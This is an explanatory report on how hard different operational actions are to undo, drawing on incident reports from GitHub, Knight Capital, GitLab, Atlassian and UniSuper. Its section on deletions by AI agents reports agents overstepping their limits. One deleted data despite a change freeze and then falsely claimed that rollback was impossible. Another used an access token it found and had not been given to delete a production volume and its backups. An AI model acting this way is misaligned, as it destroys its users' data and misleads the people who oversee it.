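Some of the missing information is in the command's arguments, which specify what it acts on. *Do I Need the Cloud?* assigns a level to the tool and its arguments together, because deleting the records that match a filter is very different from deleting all of them. Waghmare and Sufi likewise classify a tool by its broadest effect and lower the class only for specific, narrow uses. Their software followed these rules in all 738 checks, though the expected answers came from the same rules. Even the arguments can be misleading, since a database query that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data but can call a function that writes it.

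Other information about whether an action can be undone isn't in the command. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsent drafts and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text in a rich-text editor. An agent that knows only that it is about to close a tab can't tell whether the draft will come back.

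A reversibility label worked out on one server platform may describe an action that doesn't exist on another. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* that a method that restarts a copy of a program depends on the copies being replaceable. On platforms where a cloud provider runs each function on demand, customers generally can't restart a particular copy, though they can return to an earlier version of the function.

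An action's class can also change while the responder is deciding. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats a trade as partially reversible while it can still be cancelled. In the shop, a new database column is easy to remove until the first order stores data in it. This is a reason to classify an action just before taking it, as *POLAR* (2026) does by scoring reversibility from the system's current state.

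### Why a class also needs a cost

An action's class, even when correct, is a poor guide to how much trouble it would be to undo. Suppose an agent wants to change the shop's product database while the shop is closed for the night. It has a full snapshot and permission to restore it, and no customer will see the change before morning, so the action is R1. But if restoring the snapshot takes eleven hours, a mistake will keep the shop closed for much of the next day. A wrong charge that the shop can correct with a £5 refund is R2. Under the suggested rules, the agent could change the database without asking but would need approval, or a budget, for the charge.

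Zhai and colleagues assign each class a cost of undoing. An idempotent action costs nothing to undo, and a reversible one costs whatever its inverse costs, which they describe as "typically small". Compensation always has some cost, and nothing can fully correct an irreversible action, whatever the cost. They present this as a proposition, but it follows from how they defined the classes. "Typically small" is an assumption about the tools, and it fails for the shop's restoration, which took eleven hours.

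Some classes can't be applied without an estimate of what undoing the action would cost. R2 requires a bounded, knowable cost, and a pre-approved budget is useless unless someone knows how much of it an action might use. Zhai and colleagues count an action as irreversible when compensation is prohibitively expensive, so a clean-up that takes five engineers a week might be compensable for a bank but irreversible for the kitchenware shop.

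A more useful label would give both the reversibility class and the effort needed to undo the action, such as "R1, one minute" for the discount flag and "R3, three hours and two engineers" for the database failover. The responder could then work out the expected effort of undoing each action, which isn't possible with "R1" and "R3" alone.

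## Why can reversing a failover, a release or a schema migration be riskier than making it?

An estimate such as "R3, three hours and two engineers" can go out of date within minutes. A shop keeps taking orders after a failover, a new release or a change to its database structure, and those orders go into the new database, format or column. Anyone who reverses the change an hour later has to deal with an hour of data that didn't exist when the responder chose the action.

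### Two databases with different orders

The kitchenware shop replicates its orders asynchronously, so its eastern database confirms each order to the customer immediately and copies it to the western database a moment later. With synchronous replication, the customer would wait until both databases had stored the order, which is slow over long distances. Aurora, AWS's database service, copies data between regions asynchronously.

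Suppose the eastern data centre loses its network connection. It has accepted orders up to 8103, but the western replica has received only those up to 8100. The responder promotes the western replica, which gives the number 8101 to its next order, from a different customer. When the network recovers, each database holds orders that the other lacks, and both contain an order 8101. If both are for the last copper pan in stock, two customers have confirmations for the same pan.

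Reconnecting the databases won't reconcile their orders, because replication repeats one database's changes on the other, which works only if the two had the same contents to begin with. Staff have to discard one set of orders or merge the two sets.

Standard tools discard writes that exist only on the old primary. The PostgreSQL database's *pg_rewind* tool brings a former primary back into service by making its files match the new primary's. After an Aurora failover, AWS rebuilds the old region from a snapshot of the new primary, and also tries to save a snapshot of the old region's storage. If that works, the shop can search the saved copy for orders 8101 to 8103 and add them by hand. Software can renumber the orders, but a person has to decide which customer gets the pan.

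Once the copies match, the shop can return to the east through a planned switchover, which AWS's *Using switchover or failover in Amazon Aurora Global Database* recommends for failing back without losing data. The switchover requires all the databases involved to be healthy, whereas the original failover needed only the west to be working.

### GitHub's 43-second break

GitHub, which hosts software projects, had to make this kind of return in 2018. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) gives the timings.

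At 22:52 UTC on October 21, routine work to replace faulty optical equipment cut the link between GitHub's East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. During the break, the copies of GitHub's failover software on the West Coast and in a public cloud formed a majority without the eastern data centre and started promoting the western databases. When the link returned, GitHub's applications began writing to the western databases, but the eastern ones held several seconds of writes that had never reached the west.

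Monitoring raised alerts at 22:54, and by 23:02 engineers had found that many databases were in an unexpected arrangement. At 23:07 they blocked further software releases. Database specialists joined from 23:13 and looked for a way to make the eastern databases primary again. By this stage, the west had been taking new writes for nearly 40 minutes, and more kept arriving.

Staying in the west also caused problems, because GitHub's eastern applications had to send most database calls across the country and couldn't cope with the delay. GitHub decided to keep the western data even though many people would be unable to use the site. At 23:19 it paused webhooks, the automatic notices it sends to other companies' systems, and stopped building the websites it hosts.

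GitHub planned to rebuild the eastern databases from backups, let them catch up with the western ones and then switch back. It took backups every four hours but stored them remotely, and some databases held several terabytes. Staff tested the restore procedure daily but had never had to rebuild an entire cluster with it.

All the primary databases were back in the east at 11:12 the next morning, 12 hours and 20 minutes after the break. Dozens of read replicas were still hours behind, so users saw inconsistent data. GitHub had predicted recovery within two hours, assuming the replicas would catch up at a constant rate. But they slowed down as people in Europe and the US started work, and by 13:15 they were falling further behind. Extra replicas spread the load, and the replicas were back in sync by 16:24. GitHub then worked through a backlog of more than five million webhook events and 80,000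 website builds, which took until 23:03. The system dropped about 200,000 webhook notices that had passed an internal time limit.

The service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break. Few writes were stranded in the east, and one of the busiest clusters there had only 954. GitHub reported that it lost no user data, though staff were still reconciling some of the stranded writes by hand when it published the analysis. Others needed no repair because users had already repeated them.

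GitHub could have recovered sooner by discarding the western writes, but it chose to keep them, which accounts for part of the 24 hours. In hindsight, waiting a minute before failing over would also have been better, but the software could not predict that the break would be short. GitHub planned to stop the software from promoting databases across regions, which would prevent a repeat but could lengthen an outage if the eastern data centre actually failed.

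### Renaming a column

A schema migration can cause similar trouble within a single database. Suppose the developers want to rename the `last_name` column in the shop's customer table to `surname`. Renaming it takes one command, as does renaming it back, and neither changes the names stored in the column.

The software has to use the right column name, and the shop can't update twelve web servers at the same instant. *Zero Downtime Deployment with a Database* (Grzejszczak, 2016) demonstrates the problem with a small program. When the new version renamed the column, the old version, which was still running, returned an error every time it tried to save a person. Shutting down the new version didn't help, because the old one still looked for `last_name`. To go back, the responder also has to reverse the rename, and any server still running the new software then fails.

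The reverse script can also fail because of data added after it was tested. Suppose the new release also lets customers with only one name leave the surname blank, which the old column didn't allow. The reverse script renames the column and restores the old rule, and it works when the developers test it on Friday. By noon on Saturday, 40 customers have registered without a surname, so the database can't restore the rule. Staff must either fill in placeholder surnames or leave the rule off and hope the old software can handle blanks.

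Grzejszczak avoids reversing database changes altogether, partly because some, such as deletions, are close to impossible to reverse. Instead, the team rolls back only the software, and only by one version. This requires a database that works with both versions at once. Developers achieve this by adding the new structure beside the old one and removing the old one much later, a method known as expand-and-contract. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) divides it into six steps, which would look like this for the shop:

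| Step | What changes | What going back takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add | The table gains an empty `surname` column | Dropping the new column |
| 2. Write to both | The software saves names in both columns but still reads `last_name` | Reinstalling the previous software |
| 3. Copy | A script fills in `surname` for existing customers, in small batches | Nothing, because the software doesn't read `surname` yet |
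| 4. Switch reads | The software reads `surname` but still writes to both | Reinstalling the software from step 2 |
| 5. Stop writing to the old column | The software uses only `surname` | Reinstalling the software from step 4, or copying names back into `last_name` before going further back |
| 6. Remove | The table loses `last_name` | Recreating the column and refilling it |

Going back stops being easy after step 5. Until then, `last_name` is complete and current, so every earlier version of the software still works. After step 5, any program that reads only `last_name` will miss every customer who has registered since, and their number grows with each registration.

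Microsoft describes step 6 as the irreversible step. That is fair for its example, which splits a single name column into first and last names, because no script can reliably restore every name as the customer wrote it. In a plain rename, the change already becomes harder to undo at step 5, and dropping `last_name` adds little difficulty because the values are still in `surname`.

A rollback partway through can also cause errors later. Suppose the shop reaches step 2, and a customer's surname, Jones, is in both columns. The shop then goes back to the old software for a day, and she changes her name to Smith, which updates only `last_name`. When the shop tries the migration again, Microsoft's sample copying script would leave "Jones" in `surname` because it fills only blanks. Grzejszczak's sample script overwrites every row and would correct her name, but if someone ran it after step 5 had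 begun, it would replace new surnames with old ones. According to a comment in the script, it doesn't check which value is newer.

Expand-and-contract takes more work than the one-line rename because it requires several releases, with a wait between them, and someone has to find every report and scheduled job that still reads the old column. Microsoft advises against finding them by blocking access to the column, since each one found that way would cause an outage.

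### Data the old version can't read

A software rollback can fail even if nobody has changed the database structure. According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common obstacle is a change in how programs store data or communicate. If a new version compresses data before saving it, the old version can't read anything saved since the upgrade.

Even a tiny change can make a rollback disruptive. Suppose two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show they are running, and each closes the connection if the signal is late. A developer changes the interval to ten seconds. While both versions are running, servers with the old version keep cutting off those with the new one, during the upgrade and again during a rollback.

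Old software can also damage data it seems to read correctly. Suppose a new release of the shop's software lets customers add a gift message to their basket. After a rollback, the old version loads a basket, ignores the message and saves the basket without it. AWS tries to prevent this by writing programs that keep any fields they don't recognise.

For larger changes, AWS uses two releases. Suppose a service stores its data as XML and needs to switch to JSON. The first release, called Prepare, can read both formats but still writes XML. The second, Activate, writes JSON. Going back from Activate to Prepare is safe because Prepare reads both formats. Going back to the original version is safe only until JSON is activated, because the original can't read it. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between the two releases, until it is confident that it won't need the original again. It also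 checks that every server has Prepare, since any server without it couldn't read the new data.

To test rollback as well as deployment, AWS installs the new version on about half of a set of test servers, then on all of them, and then rolls it back, with simulated traffic running throughout. Some of its earlier tests missed faults because they used one server per service or updated every server at once, so the old and new versions never ran at the same time.

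In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Zhang, Yang and colleagues examined how often versions clash in this way. They searched for reports mentioning upgrades in the public bug records of eight open-source systems, most of which store or process large amounts of data. They then selected cases at random and discarded those where the new version was simply faulty. At least two people examined each of the remaining 123 failures.

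Incompatibility between two versions caused 77 of the 123 failures, or 63%. In 50 of the 77, one version couldn't parse what the other had written. In the other 27, it could parse the data but interpreted it differently. About 60% of the incompatibilities involved stored data, and the rest involved messages between servers. Of the 123 failures, 82 (67%) affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures of all kinds.

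These are failures of upgrades, so they don't show how often rollbacks fail. The sample may also underrepresent problems that users solved by returning to the old version, because they may never have reported them. But a rollback also requires one version to read data that another wrote, and failure seems more likely in that direction. Developers of a new version can study the old format and write code to convert it, though in 24 of the cases that code was faulty. The old version usually has no such code, because its developers couldn't have known what the next format would be.

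*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) automatically tested upgrades of three of the same systems and found 15 new data-format bugs in their latest stable versions. Six crashed the whole cluster of servers, and four lost or corrupted data. Going back to the old software wouldn't by itself restore data that an upgrade had lost. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2014 upgrade at the file-storage company Dropbox that caused severe data loss and took about two days to fix.

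### Knight Capital's rollback

At Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, the old software could read the new data but processed it incorrectly, with disastrous results. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the case, which Knight settled without admitting or denying the US market regulator's findings.

Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to begin on August 1, 2012. Starting on July 27, it installed the code in stages on the servers that sent orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

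The new code reused a flag that had once turned on Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into a series of smaller ones and was meant to stop sending them once that order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the traded shares and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

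On August 1, orders arrived with the flag set. The seven updated servers processed them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent out orders continuously. Staff tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders kept arriving, and those seven servers now ran Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it eventually lost over $460 million. The SEC found that removing the code made the problem worse but didn't say how much of the loss the removal caused.

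The rollback returned the seven servers to their July software, but the orders reaching them in August carried a flag whose meaning had since changed. Undoing the release properly would also have required clearing the flag on incoming orders. Disconnecting the servers from the market would have given Knight time to work this out, but the firm had no clear guidance on when to do that.

### When a rollback removes other fixes

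Even if the old version can handle all the new data, a rollback removes any fixes made since that version, such as the security patch in the shop's Friday release. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem"; a pull request is a proposed code change that awaits review. Companies are aiming for up to four times as many code changes with AI's help.

The more changes a rollback removes, the more likely it is to remove an essential fix. Suppose the kitchenware shop's developers make ten changes a day, and one in twenty is a fix that the shop can't safely lose. If they notice a bug after two days, a rollback removes about 20 changes, and the chance that at least one is an essential fix is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). At 40 changes a day, the rollback removes 80 changes and the chance rises to about 98%.

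The risk depends on how many changes accumulate before someone notices the fault, so finding faults four times faster would cancel out a fourfold increase in the rate of changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which automated checks assess each release as it spreads. But slow-acting faults, such as a wrong price on a rarely bought item, may still take days to show up.

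Frequent releases also put more versions between the current one and the last good one. Grzejszczak's method guarantees a safe rollback of only one version, and AWS can't roll back past both halves of a format change. If the shop releases each change separately, restoring the software from two days ago means rolling back 80 versions, far more than either method was designed for.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend flags and AI-written patches as alternatives, but both carry their own risks, and the researchers don't report results for either in this role.

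A flag helps only if a developer has put the faulty change behind one and the responder knows which one. Flags also leave old code in place, and that code can stop working properly while nobody is using it, as happened before Knight's losses. Deleting old code and never reusing a flag's name would reduce this risk, but developers have to find the time.

A patch can introduce a new fault. On February 29, 2012, a leap-day bug took down Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers tried to fix it with an upgrade that was incompatible with a networking component, which caused another outage that lasted three hours. AI could write such a patch faster, but the patch would still need testing. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want to separate the AI that writes code from the AI that writes its tests, so that they are less likely to share a mistake.

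Choosing a flag or writing a patch also requires a correct diagnosis, whereas a rollback can work even if nobody knows which change caused the fault. This is a strong argument for rolling back early in an incident, though it weakens as changes accumulate. It is especially strong when an AI agent is in charge, because agents often misdiagnosed the simulated failures that Clark and colleagues gave them.

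AWS advises operators to compare the running release with the earlier one, including library changes, before deciding whether to roll back. A team could do part of this work in advance by recording, with every release, the oldest version that can still safely replace it. At step 5 of the shop's column rename, the record would list the software from step 4, and a responder on Saturday would know not to go back further without first copying the names into `last_name`.

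## What does it take to get deleted data back?

The shop can go back to step 4 of its column rename because every customer's name is still somewhere in the database. Undoing a deletion requires a copy that the deletion didn't reach, a way to find it and time to restore it. The copy will be out of date, so staff also need a way to reapply whatever has changed since it was made.

### What a deletion removes

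Deleting rows removes individual records, such as one customer's orders. The shop's replica can't restore them because it copies the deletion. Restoring all of last night's backup would erase today's orders, so staff have to load the backup into a separate database and copy the missing rows back.

A volume is a virtual disk that may hold a whole database. Restoring a deleted volume is simpler than restoring deleted rows because there are no newer rows to protect, but deleting the volume may also delete its backups. The UK Ministry of Justice's *RDS Data Loss Recovery*, a guide to AWS's managed databases, describes a configuration mistake that replaces a database with a blank one. Staff can recover the data only if nobody has turned off the final snapshot that AWS takes before deleting the database.

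Deleting a cloud account or subscription can remove the servers, the databases and their copies in other regions at once. Deleting a backup doesn't affect users, so the loss may go unnoticed until someone needs the backup. Backups also expire, so if the shop keeps them for 30 days and discovers that a script has been erasing addresses for 40 days, every remaining backup may lack the addresses the script erased first.

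Staff need a log of changes made after a backup to reapply them. Suppose a shop backs up its database at 02:00 and someone deletes the orders table at 15:00. Restoring only the backup would lose thirteen hours of orders. With a log, staff can restore the backup and replay the changes up to 14:59. They must stop there because the log also contains the deletion.

### GitLab's missing backups

GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted its primary database on January 31, 2017, while trying to repair the standby copy. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), heavy load had stopped replication, and the primary had discarded change records that the standby still needed. Engineers therefore had to empty the standby's data directory and copy the whole database from the primary again.

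The copying tool seemed to hang while it waited for the primary to start sending. This was normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't cover it. At about 23:30 UTC an engineer, suspecting that leftover files were the cause, emptied the directory again, this time on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two of noticing, but it had already removed about 300 GB.

Staff then looked for a backup. They had already wiped the standby. The folder for the daily exports was empty because the export program was for an older version of the database and stopped with an error every time. The program e-mailed warnings, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked a required signature. GitLab also used disk snapshots in Microsoft's cloud, but had not turned them on for the database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough.

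The only remaining option was to use snapshots meant for loading realistic data into a test system. The scheduled one was almost 24 hours old, but an engineer happened to have taken another at 17:20 for an unrelated experiment. Copying the data back took about 18 hours because the test system's cheap disks delivered only around 60 megabits a second, or 27 GB an hour.

GitLab had not been archiving its change log, so it permanently lost about six hours of changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The projects' code was on other servers and survived. GitLab found that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

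### Atlassian's 883 sites

Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as Jira, had working backups but still needed up to two weeks to restore customer sites it deleted by mistake on April 5, 2022. According to Atlassian's review (2022), one team asked another to delete an old app from customers' sites but supplied the sites' IDs instead of the app's. The deletion command accepted either kind of ID without a warning, and between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC it deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

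Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, because the script used a standard procedure. The first customer complained at 07:46, while the script was still deleting sites, but staff didn't connect the complaint to the script until 08:53.

Atlassian's backups went back 30 days and could restore any database to a chosen moment. But each database also held the data of customers whose sites still worked, so Atlassian couldn't roll back a whole database. Staff had to extract each deleted customer's data and put it back across many separate systems, which they had done for single sites but never for hundreds.

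Atlassian first restored data by creating a new site for each deleted one. The new sites had new identifiers, so staff had to replace the old identifiers wherever other systems had stored them, including in apps made by other companies. Each batch took about 70 steps and 48 hours, and restoring everyone this way would have taken three weeks. On April 9, engineers proposed re-creating the deleted records under their old identifiers, which removed more than half the steps. Restoring a site then took about 12 hours, and Atlassian restored 771 of the 883 sites this way. The first customers got their sites back on April 8 and the last on April 18.

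The script had also deleted the contact details of the sites' administrators, so Atlassian couldn't reach many of the affected customers. Most of them couldn't use the support form because it required a valid site address.

Atlassian limited the data loss to five minutes, within its one-hour recovery point objective (the largest acceptable loss of recent data). But it missed its recovery time objective (the longest acceptable time to restore the service).

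### UniSuper's private cloud

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, kept duplicate systems in two locations and lost both at once in May 2024. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google's staff left a field blank while setting up one of the fund's private clouds. The software filled in a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. Google sent no warning because it warns customers only about deletions they request.

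Backups in Google's separate storage service survived, and UniSuper had others with a different provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* credits the outside provider alone with saving the data, but Google's account contradicts this. In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said only that the outside backups had minimised data loss and greatly helped the restoration. The outside backups would have mattered more if Google had deleted the fund's whole account.

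Staff had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. UniSuper announced the disruption on May 2, let members log in again on May 9 and restored the last member services on May 15 (UniSuper, 2024). Some balances were still missing transactions that the fund had not yet processed. UniSuper asked members who had meanwhile requested withdrawals on forms not to repeat the requests online, because it might pay them twice. It later reported that it had lost no member data (UniSuper, 2025).

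### Deletions by AI agents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies despite a freeze on changes. The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but in posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked.

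heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that this was a demonstration app, though Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, and that Replit used one database for previews, testing and production. Replit's chief executive announced that the company was separating them, The Stack reported. The undo now depends on which database the agent has damaged. According to Replit's recovery guide, returning to an earlier checkpoint restores only the development database, and production needs a separate restore by someone with permission to edit it.

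*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, describes a deletion in February 2026. Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. That file was on an old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of existing resources. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was removing the duplicates when Grigorev gave it the old state file for comparison. The agent made it the current state file and ran the command that destroys everything listed there.

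The deletion removed Grigorev's real servers, a database with 2.5 years of students' work, and the database's automatic snapshots. AWS's records showed that a backup had run at 2 a.m., but Grigorev couldn't open it. He paid for faster support, and AWS staff found a snapshot that customers couldn't see. They used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion.

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem in a test environment. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane recounts how the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database and its backups. The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses,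 but it also allowed deletions across the whole account.

The next day Crane wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane helped rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails while drivers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything newer.

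Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that Railway restored PocketOS's data within 30 minutes once the two were in contact, two days after the deletion. PocketOS's backups had looked unavailable on its own screen after the deletion. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older command that the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that command.

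The deletion was R3 in Waghmare and Sufi's terms, because recovery needed another company's help. On Saturday, Crane had good reason to think it was R4.

The July 2026 case began with a command for comparing database structures. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that a developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's production database. The agent passed that database to a tool called Prisma as its "shadow" database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma uses the shadow database as scratch space and empties it at the start of every run without asking for confirmation.

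The reset affected all 22 tables, including users and reviews. Two tables disappeared entirely because Prisma rebuilt the database structure from outdated instructions that didn't include them. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild the site and refill its database.

### What decided the outcome

| Case | What survived | Who could restore it | Time to restore | Lasting loss |
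|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | A snapshot made for testing | Its own engineers | About 18 hours | About six hours of changes |
| Atlassian | 30 days of backups | Its own engineers | 3 to 14 days | Up to five minutes of changes |
| UniSuper | Backups with Google and another provider | UniSuper and Google | Up to 14 days | No member data |
| Replit | A backup | Lemkin | Apparently within a day | About 100 hours of work |
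| DataTalks.Club | A snapshot hidden from customers | AWS | 24 hours | None reported |
| PocketOS | Disaster backups at another site | Railway | Two days, including 30 minutes of restoring | None reported |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Partial backups and other sources | The developer | Not reported | Some of the data |

Whether deleted data can be recovered depends little on whether a person or an AI agent ran the command. GitLab permanently lost thousands of records through an engineer's mistake, while DataTalks.Club and PocketOS recovered databases that AI agents had deleted.

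Separate credentials mattered more, because the customer's own account couldn't delete the copies that saved DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. For the same reason, the customers couldn't restore those copies themselves and had to wait for someone at the provider. A company can avoid that wait by keeping backups in a second account that its senior staff control and its everyday programs and agents can't use.

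Where a copy is stored matters too, but distance alone doesn't protect it, as UniSuper's two sites showed. A copy in another region may also be out of reach if the provider blocks the account that owns it. Google Cloud restricted Railway's account in May, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion (Railway, 2026).

Backups must be kept for longer than it takes to notice a deletion, so automatic snapshots that are deleted with their database are no help when the database itself is deleted. A restore drill would have revealed GitLab's empty backup folder, but a drill tests only the kind of restore that staff practise. Atlassian regularly tested its backups, but it did not test restoring hundreds of customers' data into databases that other customers were using. Grigorev now uses software that builds a new database from each night's backup and checks that the database can be read.

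The operator still affects how likely a deletion is. The PocketOS agent went looking for a credential that nobody had given it for the task, which an engineer with a login problem would be less likely to do.

### What a list of accidents can't show

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, a company that sells AI security products, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The cases show that such accidents happen repeatedly, but they don't give a rate, because the total number of agent sessions is unknown. They also can't show whether agents delete data more often than people do, because an engineer's accidental deletion rarely makes the news if the data is quickly restored.

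The entries in such collections can also be out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", and OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes Grigorev's data as lost. Both entries are AI-generated summaries, and both companies got their data back. Estimates of the usual damage based on such entries would be too high.

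In October 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of a reality show. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the broadcaster's programme director, who blamed human error and denied that an agent had acted independently. The director said the bigger problem was that the producers' backup hadn't worked, so they had to edit the season again from the raw footage.

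## Why do restarts, flag changes and added capacity sometimes cost far more than expected?

A restarted program may need hours before it can handle its normal load, even though the restart command takes seconds to type. Once the program's memory is empty, nobody can cancel the restart, although restarting seems far safer than the deletions at GitLab and Atlassian.

### What a restart destroys and sets off

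A restart destroys a program's half-finished requests, cached data and open connections to other programs, and sometimes the order in which customers are waiting. Suppose 400 customers of the kitchenware shop are queuing for a limited run of casserole dishes, and the queue exists only in the checkout program's memory. If someone restarts the program, all 400 have to rejoin, and their new order depends on whose phone reconnects first. Staff can't work out the original order unless a separate log recorded it.

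The restart also creates work, because the program has to reload its settings and data, other programs have to reconnect to it, and customers whose requests failed try again. Most of this happens in the first few minutes, before the program is running at full speed.

Changing a flag can have a similar effect. If turning off the discount calculator changes the price on every page, the shop's software has to discard and rebuild its cached pages. Turning the flag back on takes a minute, but the software then has to discard and rebuild the pages again.

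Adding capacity to one part of a system can exceed a limit in another. Suppose each web server opens 50 connections to a database that accepts at most 700. The usual twelve servers use 600. Four more servers would need another 200, so the database would refuse 100 connections. If one of the original servers lost its connections at that point, it might not get them back.

### Emptying a cache

On a busy Saturday, the shop's customers make 2,000 requests a second for pages and prices. The cache answers 95% of them, and the other 5%, or 100 a second, go to the database. Just after a restart the cache is empty, so all 2,000 go to the database. That is 20 times its usual load:

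1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20.

A more effective cache makes the jump bigger. If it normally answers 99% of requests, emptying it multiplies the database's load by 100.

Suppose the shop's database can handle 300 queries a second, three times its normal load. That is ample on a normal Saturday, but after the restart the database receives 2,000 queries a second and can handle only 15% of them.

### Clearing a backlog

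Some services keep every request that arrives while they are down and work through them afterwards. Suppose a service receives 900 requests a second, can handle 1,000, and stops for ten minutes. By the time it returns, 540,000 requests are waiting (600 seconds × 900). New requests still take up 900 of its 1,000 places each second, which leaves 100 for the backlog. Clearing it takes 5,400 seconds, or 90 minutes. In general,

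time to clear = length of outage × arrivals ÷ (capacity − arrivals).

When traffic is 500 requests a second, the backlog from the same outage takes ten minutes to clear, but at 950 it takes 190 minutes. The recovery time measured after a restart at 3 a.m., when traffic is usually light, is therefore a poor estimate for a restart at noon.

If the service handles requests in order of arrival, a request that arrives just as the service comes back has to wait about nine minutes. Few people wait that long for a web page before reloading it. Each reload adds another request to the queue, and the service still processes the original. If one customer in eight reloads once, arrivals rise to about 1,012 a second and the backlog grows instead of shrinking.

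### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes metastable failures, in which a temporary trigger overloads a system and the overload then creates enough extra work to continue after the trigger has gone. Its examples are simplified versions of failures at Facebook. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

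*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Some background activity cuts its capacity to 600, so requests begin to time out. The clients retry, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the background activity stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and the clients keep retrying.

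An empty cache can also keep a database overloaded, even without retries. In a common design, the software fetches a missing item from the database and then saves a copy in the cache. If the database is so overloaded that every query times out, the software has nothing to save, so the cache stays empty and the overload continues.

Huang and colleagues also work out when a system is safe from this. A system with normal capacity *C* will always recover once the trigger has gone if its normal load is below *C* ÷ *w*, where *w* is the most that overload can multiply the load. The limit is lower if overload also reduces capacity. With one retry per request, *w* is 2, so the service in the example is safe below 500 requests a second. With two retries the limit is 333, and with unlimited retries no load is safe. A service above the limit may still recover, especially if the trigger is brief.

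Most companies load their systems beyond the point where they would reliably recover from a spike on their own, because staying below that point means paying for machines that are usually idle. One database cluster in the study stayed below it, normally using 10% to 30% of its capacity, and recovered from a large load spike without help.

"Metastable Failures in the Wild" examines hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures, in which a temporary trigger starts a loop that keeps the system overloaded. It covers 22 failures at 11 organisations, 21 from the public reports and one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs triggered about 45%, and load spikes about 35%. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous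 decade were metastable.

The researchers used their judgement where reports gave few details, and they marked some cases as only plausible. Companies also tend to publish reports about severe outages, so the study can't show how often smaller metastable failures occur or how often systems recover from them.

In the Twitter case, engineers were testing a service under peak load on a busy day. Requests queued up, and the growing queue used more memory. The program then spent more time freeing memory, which slowed its work and lengthened the queue. Cutting the load eventually stopped the success rate from falling, but the rate stayed below target for many minutes, until the service restarted. A restart can start a metastable failure, but it can also end one by discarding the queue.

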